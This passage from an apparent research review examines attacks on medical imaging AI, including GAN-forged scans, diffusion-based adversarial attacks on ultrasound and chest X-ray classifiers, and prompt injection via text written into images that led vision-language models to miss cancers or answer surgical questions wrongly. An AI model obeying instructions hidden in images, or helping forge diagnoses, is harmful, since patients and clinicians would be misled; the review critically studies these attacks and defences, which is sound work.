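| No identity term | 75.7% / 86.7% | 97.5% / 91.4% | 99.8% / 82.2% |
| Neither term | 45.2% / 94.2% | 44.2% / 96.9% | 96.7% / 85.0% |
| Pix2Pix on random pairs | 62.2% / 0.3% | 97.6% / 0.08% | 100% / 0.1% |

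Without the disease term, the generator often left a chest radiograph almost unchanged, because a near-perfect copy of a real film looks real. Pix2Pix did produce disease, but the resulting image looked like it came from a different patient.

The disease figures are less certain than they look, because the test classifiers were right only 80% to 87% of the time on real images and had the same architecture as the classifier that guided the generator. Bortsova and colleagues found that a change that fools one network often fools another with the same architecture, even when the second was trained on data from other patients. Some altered images may therefore have fooled the test classifiers through patterns that no doctor would recognise as disease.

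#### Imitating progression

A disease that vanished between a patient's scans would arouse suspicion. If a public collection labels the stages of a disease, the attacker can train a generator for each stage. Mangaokar and colleagues did this for severe retinopathy and the later, proliferative stage. The classifier found disease in 99.6% of the severe images and matched 97.5% of them to the right patient.

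ChestX-ray14 does not grade heart enlargement, so they blended the original film with the altered one:

intermediate image = α × altered + (1 − α) × original,

with α set to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The classifier's probability of cardiomegaly rose steadily with α, and a doctor who checked several series found them plausible. A blend is a crude imitation of growth, though. Suppose a pixel just outside the real heart has a brightness of 0.2, and the false heart covers it at 0.8. At α = 0.50 it becomes 0.5, which gives the heart a grey rim where a moderately enlarged heart would have a solid edge. The researchers also made each series from a single film. In a hospital, every visit produces a new film, and the attacker would have to intercept that one too.

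### Whether physicians believed the films

Three resident physicians in internal or general medicine took part in the reader study. All had experience with chest X-rays, but none was a radiologist. They looked for cardiomegaly in 150 films without knowing that 50 were forged. Of the other films, 50 showed real cardiomegaly and 50 were healthy.

A majority of the three physicians found cardiomegaly in 80% of the forged films and 88% of the real cases. All three found it in 60% of each. The difference between 80% and 88% is not statistically significant (p = 0.41), but with 50 films in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference. In a second task, the physicians knew that some films were computer-made and tried to pick them out from an equal number of real ones. They were right 50.3% of the time on average, no better than guessing.

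The study's conditions favored the forgeries. The researchers used only diseased films, real or forged, to which their classifier gave a probability above 0.8. An attacker targeting a particular patient cannot instead choose the patient whose film turned out best. The images were also only 256 by 256 pixels, far smaller than a hospital radiograph, and radiologists reading at full size might notice blurring that nobody could see in the study. *Jekyll* suggests a GAN design that could produce larger images but does not test it.

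As with CT-GAN's false nodules, a later test could show that the finding was false without revealing the tampering. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, would show that the heart is a normal size, and doctors might well blame the misleading X-ray on the patient's posture or a shallow breath.

### A detector and a modified generator

Mangaokar and colleagues tried two ways of detecting their own forgeries. The first, which suits a hospital that has never seen a forged image, learns the normal relations between colours in real retinal photographs and flags anything unusual. It cannot work on radiographs, which are grey. Its accuracy was 60.1%. The paper's other figures fit this accuracy only if the reported values for precision and recall are swapped, in which case the detector caught 29% of the forgeries.

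The second method assumes that the hospital has examples of both real and forged scans. MesoNet, a network designed to detect faked faces in video, was trained on both and reached 99.4% accuracy on cardiomegaly and 98.1% on retinopathy.

The researchers then changed the generator without using MesoNet. Jekyll's original discriminator evaluates an image in small overlapping patches, so they added a second one that evaluates the whole image. MesoNet then detected only 6% of the forged cardiomegaly films and 70% of the forged retinal photographs. Retraining with new random seeds or different weights for the four terms had not achieved this, nor had changing the generator's layers. Training MesoNet on the new forgeries as well would probably have restored its detection rates, but a hospital would first have to obtain some.

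### Mammograms from public and private collections

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a generator that could add or remove signs of breast cancer, using 680 images from two public collections, BCDR and INbreast. Three radiologists, who knew that a computer had modified some of the images, rated each for cancer and for signs of manipulation.

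At 256 by 256 pixels, only one of the three radiologists did worse at detecting cancer on altered images, with an AUROC that fell from 0.85 to 0.63 (p = 0.06). The other two, who had been less accurate to begin with, did no worse. At 512 by 408 pixels, all three did worse, with AUROCs falling from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. But they could also reliably recognise the altered images (AUROCs of 0.92 or more), because a grid pattern had become visible and they knew from the first round what to look for.

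Some of the test images came from a private hospital collection that the generator was not trained on. The changes worked about as well on these as on the others, which suggests that an attacker can train a generator on public scans and use it on scans from elsewhere. However, the sample was very small, and a clinical mammogram has roughly a hundred times as many pixels as the test images.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used images of 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, much closer to clinical size. They trained their generators on part of a set of 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, drawn from the private archive of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The AI under attack had been trained on the same archive, and the discriminator started as a copy of that AI with a new final layer.

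The AI correctly classified 363 test images before the attack and misclassified 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it worked on 209 of 319. The high removal rate is less impressive because the AI was already prone to classifying images as healthy, having missed 30 of the 74 real cancers before the attack.

Five breast radiologists then sorted 436 images, half of them altered, into real and fake. They caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The reader who caught 71% also recognised 94% of the real images, while another caught 44% and labelled many real ones as fake. Experience did not predict success, as the best reader had seven years and the one who caught 29% had fourteen. The radiologists next studied 100 examples showing the original, the altered version and the difference side by side. On a new set, two caught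 clearly more, two caught about as many as before, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%.

These results apply to an attacker who has both the hospital's archive and a copy of its AI. An employee or a thief might have both, but an outsider would have neither. Zhou and colleagues say that external images might be usable for training, because mammography is standard and widely available, but they did not test this. The study by Becker and colleagues is the better guide to an outsider's chances, and its larger images were recognizable as fakes. Neither study shows an outsider forging a convincing mammogram at close to clinical resolution.

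### False disease and false answers

A generator's output may be a forgery, which misleads both people and software, or an adversarial example, which misleads only the software. Training does not necessarily steer the generator towards forgeries. The disease term in Jekyll's training objective rewards any change that raises the classifier's score, and the discriminator that Zhou and colleagues used started from what the target model had learned about cancer.

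To test whether an altered image would mislead a doctor as well as the AI, researchers must ask doctors for a diagnosis without warning them about the manipulation. *Jekyll* did this for cardiomegaly, and most of the selected films misled the doctors. Zhou and colleagues asked their radiologists only whether each image was real, so it is unknown how many of the 251 images would have misled a doctor too. If a radiologist could still see the tumour in an image, the attack would fail wherever a person reads every scan.

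### Editors that need no training

Since 2025, an attacker may not have to train a generator. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Med-Banana*, gave general-purpose image editors healthy chest radiographs, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with a one-line request to add a named disease. Two trained annotators compared each result with the original and scored it from 0 to 10. The best commercial editor, GPT-Image-2, averaged 6.5 for the plausibility of the disease. Two open editors scored 4.9 and 4.5, and similar versions scored about 5.3 after additional training on medical examples. These scores suggest that the forgeries are fairly plausible but imperfect. They don't show how many would deceive an unsuspecting radiologist, because the annotators could see the original.

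In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten such editors to add or remove disease in tens of thousands of real scans, then trained a detector on the results. It classified 99.2% of images correctly when trained on images from all ten editors, and 93.9% when four editors were left out of training. The second figure includes images from the six editors that were used in training. If accuracy on those images was unchanged, the detector caught only about 87% of the forgeries from the other four.

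The same change raised the detector's false-positive rate from under 1% to about 7%. Other detectors have the same weakness. *HexMIL* (2026), which presents a detector for altered CT scans, notes that current detectors still have difficulty with fakes from generators absent from their training. Detectors may still be more useful than the human eye. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that its detector outperformed human experts on a collection of fakes from twelve medical generators.

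### What public scans give an attacker

The table sets out what an attacker needs to plant a false disease in a particular patient's scan, and whether public collections supply it.

| Requirement | Supplied by public scans? |
|---|---|
| Examples of the disease | Yes |
| Examples of its stages | Sometimes |
| A classifier to check that the disease shows | Yes, the attacker can train one on the labels |
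| A way to keep the patient recognisable | Yes, if the collection shows which scans belong to the same person |
| The victim's own scan | No |
| A chance to replace it and remove the original | No |
| Knowledge of the hospital's AI | No, but a convincing forgery does not require it |

Public scans therefore let an attacker forge images, which used to take rare skill, but they don't provide access to the patient's image. Standardised positioning also makes forgery easier, since a generator has less to learn when every chest faces the detector in much the same way. Some collections also contain the radiologists' reports. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, used one of these, MIMIC-CXR-JPG, for a black-box attack that perturbs the clinical concepts in a report and generates chest X-rays to match.

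Generators trained on public scans most help people who already have the image, such as a dishonest clinic that lacked only the ability to forge scans. An intruder still has to reach the right scan in time, and public data doesn't make that easier.

Withdrawing public scan collections would do little to stop forgery now, because many people already have copies and general-purpose editors can add disease without them. It would also make forgery detectors harder to train. Mangaokar and colleagues trained the detector MesoNet on the same public scans as their forgery model.

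## Diffusion models that change the AI's answer but not the radiologist's

A generator that learns to change a classifier's score may draw a disease that a doctor would also see, or it may produce a pattern that only the classifier misreads. Two recent attacks are designed to do the second. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari et al., CVPR 2025) attacks classifiers of breast ultrasound, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan et al., 2026) uses a very similar method on chest radiographs. Both attacks pass the patient's own scan through a diffusion model and adjust the model's text input, not the pixels, until the classifier errs.

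### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image z₀, mixes in random noise ε, and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate that noise. The noisy image is

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

The step number t sets the amount of noise. At small t, aₜ is close to 1 and zₜ is nearly the original image. At the largest t, aₜ is close to 0 and zₜ is almost pure noise. The network receives zₜ, t and a caption in the form of numbers, c. Training minimises the average of

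‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network estimates to be noise. The caption steers the result because the network learned in training to use captions to help predict what lies under the noise. This is called text conditioning.

Both attacks use Stable Diffusion, which saves computing time by working on a compressed version of the image. It has three parts:

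- An autoencoder, whose encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and whose decoder turns a latent back into an image. In the equations above, z₀ is the latent.
- A U-Net, the network that estimates the noise in the latent.
- A text encoder, which turns the caption into c.

Medghalchi and colleagues used version 1.4 without any medical training. Its developers had trained it on captioned everyday pictures from the LAION collections. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) tested how well the same version generates radiology images. They requested 50 chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and 50 without, and a chest X-ray classifier could not tell the two groups apart (AUROC 0.51). After they trained the U-Net on a handful of real radiographs, the AUROC rose to 0.98. The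 unmodified model can produce images that resemble chest X-rays, but it apparently cannot depict this condition on request.

### How the text input becomes the attack

Medghalchi and colleagues repeat the following steps 500 times for each scan:

1. The encoder compresses the scan into a latent, z₀.
2. The program adds a little noise, at a random step no later than t = 50.
3. The U-Net estimates the noise, using a caption such as "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast". The program removes all of the estimated noise at once, which gives ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ.
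4. The decoder turns ẑ₀ into an image, and the target classifier reads it.
5. The program works out how each number in the text encoder affects the classifier's error, and changes those numbers to make the error larger.

At the end, the program keeps the image that is closest to the original scan.

Putting the formula for zₜ into step 3 shows where the alteration comes from:

ẑ₀ = z₀ + √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) · (ε − ε̂).

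If the U-Net estimated the noise perfectly, the latent would come back unchanged. The attack makes the estimate wrong in a direction that misleads the classifier. The square root limits how much this can alter the scan, roughly as ε limits a pixel attack, although nothing directly limits the change to any one pixel. In Stable Diffusion's usual 1,000-step schedule, aₜ is about 0.95 at step 50, so the latent changes by only about 0.23 times the error in the estimate.

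On one classifier, the attack succeeded on 83% of images with up to 20 steps of noise and on 97% with up to 50. Allowing 100 steps did not raise the success rate further, but it increased computing time from 178 to 280 seconds per image. Three minutes is a small obstacle for someone with access to the archive, since chest X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial typically waited one to two days for a report.

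The training objective also contains a term meant to keep the image faithful:

loss = −10¹⁰ × (classifier's error) + (error in the noise estimate).

The first term has a weight of ten billion, so the second can hardly matter, and removing the second lowered the success rate only from 97% to 96%. Medghalchi and colleagues kept the second term because they saw more streaks in an image made without it.

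The attack changes the numbers that the text encoder produces from the caption, but not the caption's words. Because the unmodified model contains so little medical knowledge, the text encoder probably serves as a large set of adjustable parameters rather than as a description of the scan. The name "text-guided" is therefore slightly misleading, since reading the caption would not reveal the attack, and the hospital receives only the image.

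This attacker needs the target classifier, because step 5 uses its gradient, but does not have to train a generator on public scans. Both attacks are therefore white-box. An employee of the supplier might have the classifier's weights, but most other attackers would have to use a surrogate model and hope that the altered scan also fools the target. Neither study tested this kind of transfer, and Pal and colleagues list it as future work.

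### Results on breast ultrasound

Medghalchi and colleagues used three public collections:

- BUSI has 780 images from 600 women: 133 normal, 437 with benign tumours and 210 with malignant ones.
- BUS-BRA has 1,875 images from 1,064 patients in Brazil, 1,268 benign and 607 malignant, all confirmed by biopsy.
- UDIAT has 163 images from as many patients in Spain, 110 benign and 53 malignant.

They trained three standard classifiers on each collection and attacked only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Figures in brackets are for Diff-PGD, an earlier method that builds projected gradient descent into a diffusion model.

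| Classifier | BUSI | BUS-BRA | UDIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 98% (100%) | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) |
| ResNet34 | 97% (100%) | 93% (100%) | 97% (100%) |
| SqueezeNet1.1 | 96% (74%) | 74% (75%) | 76% (77%) |

Prompt2Perturb was therefore more successful than Diff-PGD in only one of nine comparisons. Medghalchi and colleagues claim an advantage mainly in image quality, but their two measures give conflicting results. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents two images, and is 0 when they are identical. Prompt2Perturb scored better on LPIPS in all nine comparisons, with values of 0.08 to 0.15 against 0.12 to 0.31 for Diff-PGD. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas, and is 1 for identical images. Diff-PGD scored better on SSIM in seven of the nine.

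The ultrasound study's comparison with ordinary projected gradient descent is hard to believe. Projected gradient descent succeeded on only 16% to 57% of images, while the cruder fast gradient sign method, with a somewhat larger pixel limit, reached 49% to 98%. When Finlayson and colleagues ran white-box projected gradient descent with a smaller limit, their three medical classifiers got every image wrong. The ultrasound study probably used poor settings for projected gradient descent, so the attack's low success rate there is weak evidence that diffusion attacks are stronger.

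No clinician looked at the altered ultrasound images. The attack changes the classifier's answer, but a radiologist would have to confirm that a malignant tumour still looks malignant afterwards. The images were also only 224 by 224 pixels.

### Results on chest radiographs

Pal and colleagues put an invented word into the caption ("chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is the invented word) and train the text encoder as before. Their attack on a single disease minimises the classifier's error relative to the opposite of the correct answer. For the multi-disease task, which has 15 labels, the objective is

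loss = −(classifier's error on the correct labels) + (visible difference from the original),

where a separate network, VGG19, measures the visible difference. A multi-disease attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease that was present, while its other answers may change freely.

The paper does not identify its radiograph dataset, though the labels it mentions would fit ChestX-ray14. It also does not specify the training data for its version of Stable Diffusion. This omission matters more, because a version trained on radiographs could generate real signs of disease, and a change in the classifier's answer might then be correct.

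The table gives the AUROC of each classifier.

| Task and classifier | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.7931 | 0.4531 | 0.4496 | 0.3885 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.7561 | 0.7451 | 0.6894 | 0.5646 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.6777 | 0.6625 | 0.5337 | 0.4032 |
| Multi-disease, DenseNet | 0.8319 | 0.5641 | 0.5373 | 0.4878 |
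| Multi-disease, ResNet | 0.7810 | 0.5027 | 0.5380 | 0.4531 |
| Multi-disease, EfficientNet | 0.7989 | 0.4959 | 0.5080 | 0.4441 |

The diffusion attack degraded performance the most in every row, but the pixel attacks again look too weak. Projected gradient descent lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) by only 0.011, far less than Finlayson and colleagues achieved on a similar network. In the atelectasis rows, it seriously degraded only DenseNet's performance. This pattern would make sense if the researchers had computed the altered films on DenseNet and reused them on the other two classifiers, but they do not report doing so.

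Some of the classifiers also performed poorly before the attack. EfficientNet's AUROC of 0.6777 means it scored a random film with atelectasis above a random film without it only about two-thirds of the time. Many of its scores must lie close together, so small changes can reorder them. A commercial product with a higher AUROC may be harder to mislead.

DenseNet's AUROC of 0.3885 also shows that many individual attacks failed. A successful attack on the atelectasis task pushes a diseased film's probability below 0.5 or a healthy film's above it. If every attack had succeeded, every diseased film would have scored below every healthy one, and the AUROC would be zero. Instead, the diseased film still scored higher in 39% of diseased-healthy pairs. Pal and colleagues don't report the success rate, which someone trying to alter one patient's result would want to know.

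### What reconstruction does without an attack

Every image in these studies passes through an autoencoder that discards fine detail, then through a round of noising and denoising. Either step might lower a classifier's accuracy even without an attack. The obvious control is to run the same steps with the original text encoder and test the classifier on the output. Neither Medghalchi and colleagues nor Pal and colleagues report doing this.

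Chambon and colleagues ran part of this control for another purpose. They passed 1,000 chest radiographs from the public collection MIMIC-CXR through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran a DenseNet on the reconstructions. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.805 on the originals and 0.807 on the reconstructions. The average AUROC over 12 findings fell from 0.797 to 0.793. The largest drop was for lung lesions, from 0.766 to 0.728, perhaps because detecting small lesions depends on detail that the autoencoder removes.

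The autoencoder alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 0.40 on atelectasis. Ordinary blurring makes a classifier's output more random, which brings the AUROC towards 0.5, so values as low as 0.39 and 0.40 also suggest that the attack pushed the classifier towards wrong answers. The multi-disease values, from 0.44 to 0.49, are much closer to what a loss of information could produce, so the missing control matters more there.

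Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, also found that compression preserves diagnostic information. They tested five autoencoders, including the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, on four medical image collections. Classifiers trained on reconstructed images did about as well as classifiers trained on the originals (p = 0.375). But a hospital's model was trained only on originals, so it may respond differently to reconstructions.

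Much of the difference that Pal and colleagues measured between their altered films and the originals could also come from the autoencoder's reconstruction rather than the attack. Their altered films had an SSIM of 0.908 relative to the originals, compared with 0.849 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.812 for projected gradient descent and 0.516 for the fast gradient sign method. In Chambon and colleagues' test, reconstruction alone gave 0.93 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.85 on CheXpert, another public collection. The comparison is rough, since Dombrowski and colleagues obtained 0.983 with the same autoencoder on films from MIMIC-CXR.

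The autoencoder may leave a visible clue. Chambon and colleagues had a radiologist compare 100 reconstructions with their originals. The reconstructions scored 4.51 out of 5 on average and nearly always preserved the diagnostic features, but small letters were scrambled beyond recognition in almost every film. Some wires and rib edges were also blurred. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) reports blurred letters and a loss of sharpness on chest images with a different autoencoder.

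Radiographs usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, so a hospital could have software check that the letter is crisp. An attacker could defeat this check by copying the original letter into the altered film. Newer autoencoders may also keep the letter crisp enough to pass. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, an autoencoder from the Flux family reconstructed chest films with less than a third of the squared error of Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

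### Whether the correct reading stays the same

Researchers who limit the change to each pixel use that limit as a substitute for checking that the diagnosis is the same. Diffusion attacks have no such limit, so people have to check the reading directly. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition for attacks of this kind. An altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example of x if

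- people give x′ the same label as x;
- the model is right about x and wrong about x′;
- people's ratings of how modified the images look differ, on average, by no more than a small tolerance between altered and original images.

Fazlija and colleagues tested the third condition on six published attacks, three of them based on diffusion models. 346 participants rated everyday photographs on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, with a tolerance of 0.2. All six attacks failed. The participants were members of the public who had been told to look for alterations, and several attacks worked by changing colours, which radiographs don't have. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust claims of imperceptibility that haven't been tested on people.

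Pal and colleagues did ask for a clinical opinion. The diagnostic reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis films and 73.8% of the multi-disease films. They describe this as an initial assessment, and it appears to rest on one clinician. The paper does not give the number of films, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. The 73.8% appears only in the abstract, and the results and discussion sections report only the more favourable 95.9%. It is also unclear whether the clinician saw the original and altered films side by side, which would make it easier to give the same reading twice.

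The clinician's reading changed for the other 26.2% of multi-disease films. The attack may have altered the signs of disease in these films. If so, they are not clean adversarial examples, because the original label may no longer be correct and the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The clinician may also have been inconsistent, since doctors sometimes read the same film differently on two occasions, especially with 15 possible labels. Having the clinician read some unaltered films twice would show how often this happens. Without that control, 26.2% could overstate the share of films whose diagnosis changed.

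Pal and colleagues could have made the main result much stronger by recalculating the AUROC on only the films whose reading stayed the same. If the AUROC remained as low, the films whose reading changed would not matter much to the result.

The definition's second condition is also a problem because Pal and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the classifier is wrong afterwards, even if it was wrong beforehand. A film that the classifier already misclassified would count as a success even if the attack did nothing. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such cases, as do Medghalchi and colleagues. AUROC is less affected because Pal and colleagues also report it for the unaltered films.

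Keeping the radiologist's reading unchanged matters most to an attacker when a radiologist will see the altered scan. When autonomous software clears normal films, leaving the disease visible is a disadvantage for the attacker, because a later reviewer would see what the software missed.

### Smoothing, compression and adversarial training

Pal and colleagues tried to defend the EfficientNet classifier in the multi-disease task. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to make the file smaller. Both take little computation, and a hospital could apply them to every film. Adversarial training retrains the classifier on altered films together with their correct labels. The table gives the AUROC under attack after each defence. The AUROC without any attack or defence was 0.7989.

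| Attack | No defence | Gaussian smoothing | JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 50% altered films | Adversarial training, 75% altered films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

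Smoothing removes changes that alternate quickly from pixel to pixel (high-frequency noise). Suppose a filter replaces each pixel's value with half of that value plus a quarter of the value of each neighbour in its row. A change of +1, −1, +1, −1 along the row disappears, because ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. If an attack raises eight consecutive pixels by 1, the six in the middle keep the whole change and the two at the ends keep three quarters of it.

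A diffusion attack can produce the broader kind of change. It alters the latent, in which each number influences a whole patch of the image, and the decoder turns the alteration into slight differences in texture, edges and shading. Medghalchi and colleagues write that the early noise steps they use mostly affect edges and fine texture, so some of the change is probably still fine. But this fine change may resemble the fine structure of real tissue. A filter strong enough to remove it would also remove small nodules and the thin line marking the edge of a collapsed lung.

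This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. Smoothing did almost nothing against the pixel attacks either, although these are supposed to consist largely of high-frequency noise. It raised the AUROC by 0.013 against the fast gradient sign method and by 0.014 against the diffusion attack. Perhaps the smoothing was too gentle to matter, or perhaps it harmed the classifier about as much as the attack. Pal and colleagues do not report the strength of the smoothing or its effect on unaltered films.

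Adversarial training worked better. With 75% altered films, it recovered about 26% of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack and about 34% of that lost to projected gradient descent. But an AUROC of 0.5362 is still close to guessing and too low for clinical use.

Even this small gain may be overstated. Levy and colleagues showed that defences often fail against attacks designed around them, and Pal and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the altered films against the retrained classifier, as a white-box attacker would.

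The labels may also have limited the defence. Adversarial training assumes that an altered film still shows what the original showed, and Pal and colleagues gave every altered film its original label. If the attack changed the signs of disease in some multi-disease films, the classifier was trained on wrong labels for those films. A radiologist could check a sample of the altered films before training, which would take far less time than checking them all.

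### Generating films from altered reports

CoRPA, the black-box attack by Rafferty and colleagues, uses a diffusion model differently. It needs neither the target's gradient nor any answers from the target. It starts from the written report, not from the scan:

1. A program searches the report for 17 clinical concepts, such as "mass", "consolidation" or "enlarged heart". Each belongs to one of six labels: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumonia or pneumothorax.
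2. It changes the list of concepts at random, in one of two ways. It may exchange one sign of the patient's disease for another sign of the same disease, or it may add signs of a second disease.
3. It deletes and inserts sentences, taken from other reports, to match the new list.
4. Stable Diffusion generates a chest radiograph from the altered report.

Public scans do help the attacker here. Rafferty and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to chest radiographs using MIMIC-CXR-JPG, starting from published weights that other researchers had already adapted to the same collection. A radiologist needed less than an hour to list the clinical concepts. The attack is black-box, but the generator and the seven target classifiers were all trained on MIMIC-CXR-JPG.

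Rafferty and colleagues generated 14,360 images from 3,590 test films. The seven classifiers were wrong on an average of 47.3% of the images in which only the signs of the same disease changed, and 88.2% of those in which the program added a second disease. The headline figure of 80.1% combines both groups, and about four fifths of the images had a second disease.

Whether the correct label stays the same depends on the kind of change. Replacing one sign of a disease with another sign of the same disease should leave the label unchanged, provided the generator draws what the report describes. Adding a disease changes the label by design, and Rafferty and colleagues accept an answer as correct only if the classifier ranks the old and new labels as its top two. Those images test the harder task of recognising two diseases in a new film, and are not adversarial examples of the original film.

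The scoring rule is especially strict for healthy patients. According to the paper's numbers, about 56% of the images with an added disease began with a healthy film. For these, the classifier must rank both "healthy" and the added disease, such as "pneumonia", above everything else. A classifier that correctly reported pneumonia and gave "healthy" a low score would count as fooled. This probably accounts for a large part of the 88.2%.

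The 47.3% figure is more informative, but no radiologist confirmed that the generated films show the diseases in the reports, and Rafferty and colleagues did not generate films from unaltered reports for comparison. The seven classifiers had mean AUROCs of 0.524 to 0.547 on the generated films, barely better than guessing, and 0.653 to 0.848 on real films. The difference might come from the altered reports or from a generator that draws pneumonia badly.

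CoRPA would be of little use for changing a particular patient's result. It generates the whole film from text, so the ribs, heart and shoulders are not the patient's, and a comparison with earlier films should reveal the substitution. Prompt2Perturb and the attack by Pal and colleagues start from the patient's own scan and mostly preserve its anatomy, but they require access to the classifier's weights.

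## Instructions hidden in images read by vision-language models

A sentence written into an image may be enough to make a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, give a wrong answer. This is much simpler than the diffusion attacks on ultrasound and chest radiographs, which require the classifier's weights, or an attack prepared on a surrogate model, which requires at least a good guess at how the target was built.

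### Why the model follows text in an image

In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the image as one sequence, and writes its answer from that.

Developers train these models to follow written instructions and to read text in images, because users want help with documents and charts. Once text from an image is in the model's input sequence, nothing in the design reliably separates it from text the user typed. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. The weakness also exists without images. In *Vulnerability of Large Language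 Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injected text led commercial models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated consultations.

A pixel attack has to find a pattern that one particular network misreads, so the attacker needs gradients from that network or a surrogate. An instruction written in the image works through its meaning, so it can affect any model that can read it. A scan with such an instruction still resembles an adversarial example because its correct reading has not changed, but a threat model that only limits pixel changes describes this attack poorly.

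Some models also make little use of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Four systems kept about half of their correct answers when they swapped the radiograph for one with the opposite label. In such models, the image does less to counteract a false statement in the text.

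### Four models of 2024 and 18 images of cancer

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound of the liver, endoscopy, microscope slides, and photographs of melanomas. They tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core in the summer of 2024. They excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

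The injected instruction asked for a normal description. The researchers put it in one of three places:

- in the typed prompt, next to an unaltered image
- in the image itself, on a plain background
- in a separate image sent just before the scan

In the two image-based versions, the lettering was clear, tiny or very faint. The faint lettering was dark grey on black, a difference of only 17 steps on a 256-level scale. Each combination ran three times.

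| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper reports 594 attacks, although its sample sizes for the miss rates with injection add up to 509. All the attacks use the same 18 images, so the study is better evidence that the attack works than of how often it would work on other scans. Because every image showed a cancer, the study doesn't show whether text could also make these models report cancer in healthy tissue.

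Tiny and faint lettering misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as clear lettering. But Claude 3 missed only 14% of cancers when the lettering was faint, compared with 69% when it was clear, and Claude 3.5's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%. Claude 3 missed 35% of cancers with no injection, so it probably could not read the faint text. Making text hard for a radiologist to see may therefore also make it hard for the model to read. Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny text as not obvious to human observers, but they do not report testing it on radiologists.

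One countermeasure tested was a reminder in the prompt that the model should behave ethically. Another had a second copy of the model look for malicious content in the image and correct the first answer. Neither helped Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, even in combination. The reminder cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy was a weak check because it read the same image, including the injected sentence.

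### Newer models and surgical video

Those results come from models that their makers have since replaced. In February 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues ran a similar test on four models, three from 2025 and one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024 (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, 2026). The models had to answer questions about 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies, such as whether a needle was still in the abdomen or whether a polyp was visible.

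Here the injected text was a false statement rather than an instruction. The researchers either typed it into the prompt or displayed it in a corner of the video, where it looked like another program's status line. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | No injection | Typed text | First frame only | Last frame only | First half of clip | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
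| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

In a fair comparison between generations, the newer of the two Gemini models lost 30 percentage points when the text stayed on screen throughout, and the older one lost 52. Gemini 2.5 Pro also warned occasionally that the overlay did not match the video, but it still answered half the questions wrongly.

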